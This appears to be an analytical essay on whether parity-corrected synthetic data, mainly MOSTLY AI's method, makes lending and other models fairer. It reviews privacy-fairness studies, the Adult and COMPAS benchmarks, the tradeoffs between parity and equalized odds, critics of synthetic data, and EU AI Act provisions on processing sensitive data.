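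In *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022), synthetic census data with a reduced minority share tended to produce less fair models. On COMPAS, the minority share was preserved, and fairness was less likely to decline. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found that privacy protection alone could widen gaps between groups. Fairness corrections then narrowed the parity gap by about 9 percentage points on average but widened the accuracy gap between groups by about 2 points.

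Privacy protection does not have to do this damage. In *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness*, Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on data from one private generator, MWEM PGM, were about as accurate and fair as those trained on real data. Golob and colleagues call privacy and fairness "nearly independent". After the milder cut, the average gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 whether ε was 1, 10 or 1,000. However, one of their private generators failed in 47% of its runs, giving every synthetic person the same outcome.

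Synthetic data that is as fair as the real data also keeps the real data's bias. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that fairness measures on private synthetic data differed from those on real data by less than 0.1 on average. Auditors want the original bias preserved, but an error of 0.1 would be half the gap between men and women in the Adult dataset. An organisation that wants to remove the bias needs a separate correction.

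In *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data*, Sarmin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained a generator with penalties for both privacy and parity. MOSTLY AI had used a similar penalty for parity in 2021. The new generator had the best parity results on three of four data sets. It was more accurate than ADS-GAN but protected privacy less well, so users still had to choose what mattered most.

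In *SAFES*, Giddens and Liu (2024) instead generated private synthetic data first and then corrected it for fairness. The correction uses no privacy budget because it does not access the original records. On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, they report much better fairness with "relatively low utility loss". They also cite research in which fairness corrections left disadvantaged groups bearing more of the privacy risk.

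### What Adult and COMPAS measure

Much of this evidence, like the company's, comes from the Adult and COMPAS datasets. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found that Adult's $50,000 cut-off was unusually high for 1994, at the 76th percentile of American incomes and the 89th among women. A simple model classified 92.7% of women correctly but only 85% of people overall, because so few women earned more than the cut-off.

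Ding and colleagues recovered the actual incomes from the original survey and moved the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000. With three standard corrections, parity reduced accuracy significantly more at cut-offs near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. The company's 1.4-point accuracy loss on Adult may therefore understate the loss for a bank that approves about half its applicants.

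They also used newer census data to train models in one American state and test them in another. The models could be more or less fair in the second state. A bank that corrects its data for one region therefore can't assume that its model will be fair elsewhere. This is why van Breugel and colleagues tie fairness to a particular population.

The outcomes recorded in the COMPAS data are an unreliable measure of crime. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) that the data records whether police arrested people again, which depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Such data also lacks this outcome for defendants whom judges kept in jail. A smaller gap in predicted arrests is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts crime more fairly.

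### Synthetic data in use

For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 developers and 10 experts on responsible AI in the United States. Most of the developers worked with text from language models rather than parity-corrected tables, so the interviews don't test Ebert's method, but they do show how organisations handle synthetic data under pressure.

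Some developers had turned to synthetic data because existing data represented certain groups badly, a reason Ebert would recognise. Yet many developers said that synthetic data depicted smaller groups inaccurately, and one compared the result to "a caricature of that group". Another wanted test prompts reflecting different cultures, but all the responses were about tacos because of a single example in the instructions. Developers mostly checked synthetic data by reading through samples, and some said that deadlines left little time even for that. To find a parity gap in a downstream model, someone has to train the model and measure its decisions on real people, because reading rows of a table would not reveal it.

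The people who use a risk score can change its effect. Bao and colleagues report that many judges ignore risk tools' recommendations, and that some studies suggest judges depart from them more often for black defendants. Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for defendants with the highest scores on one tool, although the tool's guidelines advised against using it that way.

None of these studies measures what happens when a real bank, employer or court uses parity-corrected data. If a bank's corrected model approves 50 women instead of 40, a benchmark can count the ten extra approvals, but it can't show whether those ten women would repay, because the old records contain no repayments from people the bank refused. It also can't show whether loan officers would overrule the model. To find out, the bank would have to introduce the model in some branches and not others, and compare approvals,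 overrides and repayments for women and men.

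## Arguments about whether parity is the right goal

A bank would need a reason to want equal approval rates for women and men, even if a trial showed that its corrected model produced them. MOSTLY AI itself has explained when equal rates are the wrong aim. In a post from its 2020 series, it borrows the writer David Weinberger's example of an imaginary factory where a machine sorts fresh tomatoes into a bin for spaghetti sauce and throws rotten ones away.

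In this world 80% of tomatoes are red and 20% are yellow. The company considers parity "a perfectly fine measure" if both colours rot equally fast. It then imagines that yellow tomatoes rot a little faster on the way to the factory. The post gives no figures, but if a batch held 80 red tomatoes, 5% of them rotten, and 20 yellow ones, 15% of them rotten, it would contain 76 fresh red tomatoes and 17 fresh yellow ones, or 93 in all.

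A perfect machine would accept 95% of the red tomatoes and 85% of the yellow ones, which violates parity. A machine that satisfies parity and still accepts 93 tomatoes must accept 93% of each colour, on average 74.4 red and 18.6 yellow. It throws away at least 1.6 fresh red tomatoes and puts at least 1.6 rotten yellow ones in the sauce, however well it sorts.

MOSTLY AI, whose product offers only parity, admits that enforcing parity here "actually introduces some unfairness" and would make a perfect machine worse. It adds that parity usually costs an organisation more money than other fairness measures do and can seem "highly unfair" to an individual.

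The tomato example counts against parity in lending only if women's lower approval rate, like the faster rotting, reflects a real difference in what the bank is trying to predict. Ebert and Soukup instead start from a perfect world in which sex makes no difference to income. Much of the argument about parity is about whether the groups really differ in the case at hand. In medicine they often do. If a disease is more common in men, equal rates of diagnosis mean missing some sick men or treating some healthy women.

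Ebert has urged caution about health records for a different reason. In Tech Brew's *Synthetic data can help create less biased data sets* (2022), she said the method can correct a bias where the data contains "some examples of what you would like to see", such as a few high-earning women. But some illnesses present differently in women, and if researchers have studied too few women with heart disease, synthetic data can't supply the missing knowledge.

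### Equal error rates

Equalized odds, which here means making each kind of mistake equally often for both colours, avoids the tomato problem because it takes into account which tomatoes are actually fresh. A perfect machine satisfies equalized odds because it makes no mistakes. This is why MOSTLY AI says equalized odds usually conflicts less with accuracy.

Suppose the machine judges 90% of fresh tomatoes and 90% of rotten ones correctly, whatever their colour. It satisfies equalized odds, but it accepts 86% of the red tomatoes and only 78% of the yellow ones. About 68% of the red tomatoes it discards are also fresh, compared with 39% of the yellow ones, because a smaller share of the red tomatoes were rotten to begin with.

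The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that this problem affects any imperfect yes-or-no classifier, according to Zhao and Gordon's *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). When base rates differ, meaning that the target is more common in one group than in the other, such a classifier can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable predictions across the groups. An organisation that rejects parity therefore still has to choose between the two.

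Ebert and Soukup promised results on equalized odds in 2020, but MOSTLY AI does not appear to have published them. Krchova and colleagues left definitions of fairness other than parity to future work.

They also gave a practical reason for using parity: a generator can control it without feedback from downstream models. Parity needs only two columns, such as sex and income. Equalized odds also needs a model's predictions, which do not exist when the data owner generates the data, so it is harder to combine with Ebert's idea of correcting the data once and handing it over. MOSTLY AI therefore chose its definition partly because it was easy to build, which is not evidence that the definition suits a particular bank.

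### The price of parity

Zhao and Gordon proved how much error parity makes unavoidable. A group's error rate is the share of its members whom the model labels wrongly. Suppose that 31% of men are high earners and a model gives that label to 25% of men. At least 6% of men must have the wrong label, because otherwise the two shares would match. The same holds for women, so if the model labels the same share r of both groups as high earners:

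men's error rate ≥ |men's base rate − r|

women's error rate ≥ |women's base rate − r|

Together, the two distances from r can't be shorter than the distance between the base rates themselves. Therefore:

men's error rate + women's error rate ≥ |men's base rate − women's base rate|

The same rule applies to the tomatoes. The parity machine misclassifies at least 2% of the red tomatoes and 8% of the yellow ones. These add up to 10%, which is the difference between the shares of red and yellow tomatoes that are fresh. If a model satisfies parity only approximately, the minimum sum of its two error rates falls by the size of the remaining parity gap.

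In the version of the Adult census data that Zhao and Gordon used, the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under parity the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 19.7%. The minimum overall error is much lower, because women make up only 32.7% of the records. If the model labels every man correctly, the overall error can be as low as 0.327 × 19.7%, or about 6.4%.

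That minimum assumes that the women's rate rises to the men's, as in MOSTLY AI's 2023 method. If the overall share of high earners stays fixed, as in the 2021 method, the same calculation gives about 8.7%. Lowering the men's rate to the women's gives about 13.3%. Raising the women's rate has the lowest overall error of the three, but it puts all of the unavoidable mistakes on women, the smaller group. Zhao and Gordon warn that a low overall error can hide a high error for a minority.

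Ebert and Soukup misstate the result when they call the difference in base rates "a provable lower bound on the accuracy". Read literally, this would mean a model is right at least 20% of the time. The theorem puts a lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates. The 2021 paper that Ebert co-wrote cites Zhao and Gordon only as agreeing with its results and does not mention this bound.

The limit is also less severe in practice than it sounds, because ordinary models are nowhere near perfect. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network to predict income while a second network tried to guess each person's sex from the first one's internal calculations. Penalising the first network whenever the second succeeded pushed it towards parity:

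| Penalty weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

Even without a penalty, the error rates summed to 0.275, well above the minimum of 0.197. Removing most of the gap in favourable predictions added less than one point of overall error. The strongest penalty then added 3.5 points of error and barely narrowed the gap further, so trying to close the rest of it may make the model much less accurate. Equalising the rates of favourable predictions also did not make the model equally reliable for both sexes, as the difference between men's and women's error rates only fell from 0.115 to 0.112.

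### Errors against an unfair record

All of these calculations count an error whenever the model disagrees with the record. Suppose that 50 men and 50 women would have repaid a loan at the bank whose officers approved 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A model that approved exactly those 100 people would satisfy parity and make no mistakes about repayment, but measured against the officers' decisions, it would be counted as wrong about at least 10% of the men and 10% of the women. It could avoid those errors only by copying the officers' prejudice.

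Equalized odds has the opposite weakness here. A model that reproduced all the officers' decisions would have no recorded errors in either group, so it would satisfy the criterion while refusing the same women they refused.

This defence of parity is strongest when the data record people's decisions. It is weaker for the census data MOSTLY AI relied on most, because income is a fact. If a woman earned $40,000, a model that labels her a high earner is wrong, even if her employer should have paid her more. One can still argue that she should not suffer twice for being underpaid, but that concerns what a lender owes her and does not make the prediction correct.

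If a bank distrusts the loan officers' decisions recorded in its data, it can also train a model on repayments instead of approvals, though it has no repayment records for the people it refused. Tiwald and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Gates and others of automated underwriting, in which software assesses mortgage applications. Adopting the software contributed to a 30% rise in approval rates for minority and low-income applicants, and predictions of default became more accurate. Parity is easier to defend when there is no trustworthy outcome, such as repayment, to predict.

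### Critics of synthetic data as a remedy

*Battling Bias in Synthetic Data*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, makes the mildest objection and the one that refers most directly to MOSTLY AI. It describes the company's census and COMPAS experiments and says that changing the balance of high earners is "trading one type of bias for another". It also quotes the head of Hazy, a rival vendor, who called such adjustments "distorting reality".

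The remark uses "bias" to mean both inaccuracy and unfairness. Corrected census data describes 1994 inaccurately, but that doesn't determine whether a model trained on it treats people unfairly. The distinction appears in the newsletter's next sentence, which gives the aim as fair outcomes and not necessarily accurate data. Giving up accuracy for fairness does harm when the original data was right, as with the fresh red tomatoes in the bin. In lending, it can also harm the people it is meant to help, if they receive loans they can't repay.

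In *Generating reality and silencing debate*, Helm, Lipp and Pujadas (2024) call synthetic data a "discursive device", meaning that it changes how people talk about a problem as well as what software does. They argue that if a company presents discrimination as a fault in the data and then announces that it has repaired the data, people may stop asking about the institutions that produced it. They say the industry's habit of contrasting "real" with "synthetic" data adds to this by making only the real data seem to need ethical scrutiny.

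They do not name MOSTLY AI. Their examples of companies promising "unbiased" data or less bias are Syntheticus and IBM, and the method they describe there is adjusting how often features such as skin colour appear, which is closer to up-sampling than to parity correction. But some of their argument fits MOSTLY AI well. They criticise the idea that "we can simply invent the reality we want", which is very close to Ebert's talk of modelling data on the world one would like to see. Michael Platzer, a co-founder of the company, wrote in 2021 that models trained on fair synthetic data "will be fair by design". Tech Brew disputed that promise, and a manager who believed it would have little reason to check the models for bias.

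A correction can equalise the approvals made by the bank's model while the officers who turned women down stay in their jobs and behave as before. But someone has to measure the 20-point gap before correcting it, and the bank could just as well respond by opening an inquiry. The article's claim about silence is plausible but untested, since the article is a commentary and offers no evidence that organisations that buy synthetic data investigate discrimination less than others do.

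In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Toh and Park (2025) argue that advocates of synthetic data attribute bias to a lack of diversity in the training data, when bias actually comes from social and political inequality. Their abstract names no company. The criticism applies to the face-recognition example, where the remedy is more pictures of black women. It applies less well to parity correction, since the 2021 paper explicitly attributes biased data to historic discrimination.

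Toh and Park also object to the assumption that a neutral, unbiased state exists and that engineers can produce it artificially. This objection applies more closely to Ebert and Soukup, who derive the goal of parity from a perfect world. Others might imagine that world differently, for instance as one where people with the same job and hours earn the same, whatever the overall rates for women and men. Toh and Park's strongest claim is that synthetic data worsens inequality and creates new forms of it. The erratic results for the smallest racial groups in MOSTLY AI's own test show that this can happen, but the large reductions in the parity gap show that it doesn't have to.

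### Who chooses the definition

Ebert thinks the need for an exact definition forces people to debate fairness, which is a reply to the worry about silence and has some merit. A loan officer can go a whole career without saying what counts as treating women fairly, but someone configuring a synthetic data generator has to name an outcome and the groups to compare.

MOSTLY AI offers a narrower choice than the debate Ebert describes, however, because users can choose the columns but not the definition of fairness. A bank's ethics committee might decide that equal error rates suit its lending better than parity, only to find that the software has no such setting. The vendor has already made the most contested decision. The committee could use another tool, but a busy committee may well assume that experts recommend the available setting.

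MOSTLY AI raised this problem itself in its post about tomatoes, which asked who selects the protected groups and the requirements. The post quoted Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, who said that computer scientists and developers would not solve such issues alone. It recommended involving a diverse set of people who understand the whole decision process, but this does not guarantee that loan applicants would be included. Helm and colleagues worry that synthetic data concentrates such decisions in the data science departments of powerful companies.

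A bank could partly answer that objection by publishing the target, the groups, the strength of the correction and its reasons for preferring parity. Outsiders could then dispute the choice. Without such a record, the debate that Ebert hopes for may happen only inside the bank, or not at all.

### Discrimination law and sensitive data

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell divide fairness measures into "bias preserving" ones, such as equalized odds, which take the recorded outcomes as the standard, and "bias transforming" ones, such as parity, which do not. They argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to avoid adding to it, so using a measure that preserves the inequality in the record needs justification. Their argument supports MOSTLY AI's choice of parity over equalized odds, but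 it doesn't make equal rates a legal duty in every case.

European law also restricts the data that a correction can use. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally let providers of high-risk systems process "special categories" of personal data to correct bias, under strict conditions. The GDPR's list of these categories includes ethnic origin and health but not sex, so the restriction matters more for correcting racial gaps than for correcting the gap between women and men.

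Lawmakers rewrote this permission in July 2026. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they call bias correction a "substantial public interest" and extend the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems or that provide or use other AI systems. They cite risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of where bias can do harm. The new Article 4a replaced Article 10(5) and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

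The main duties for high-risk systems come later. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

Article 4a lets an organisation process sensitive data only where this is "strictly necessary" and where other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not do the job effectively. A vendor that could check its model for racial bias on a synthetic copy would therefore struggle to justify asking for the real records. The rule favours the kind of hand-over Ebert recommends.

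The company that makes the synthetic copy, however, must process real data on ethnicity first and show why that is necessary, because MOSTLY AI's method needs the sensitive attribute in the original data. If the company never collected that attribute, it can't use the method to correct the bias.

Article 4a also bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data and requires its deletion once the bias is corrected. An owner could comply by generating the synthetic data in-house, deleting the ethnicity column from its real records and sharing only synthetic ones. But the models in MOSTLY AI's 2021 experiment used the sensitive attribute as an input. A lender with such a model would need to know each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the model, and a permission to correct bias that requires deleting the data afterwards probably does not cover this.
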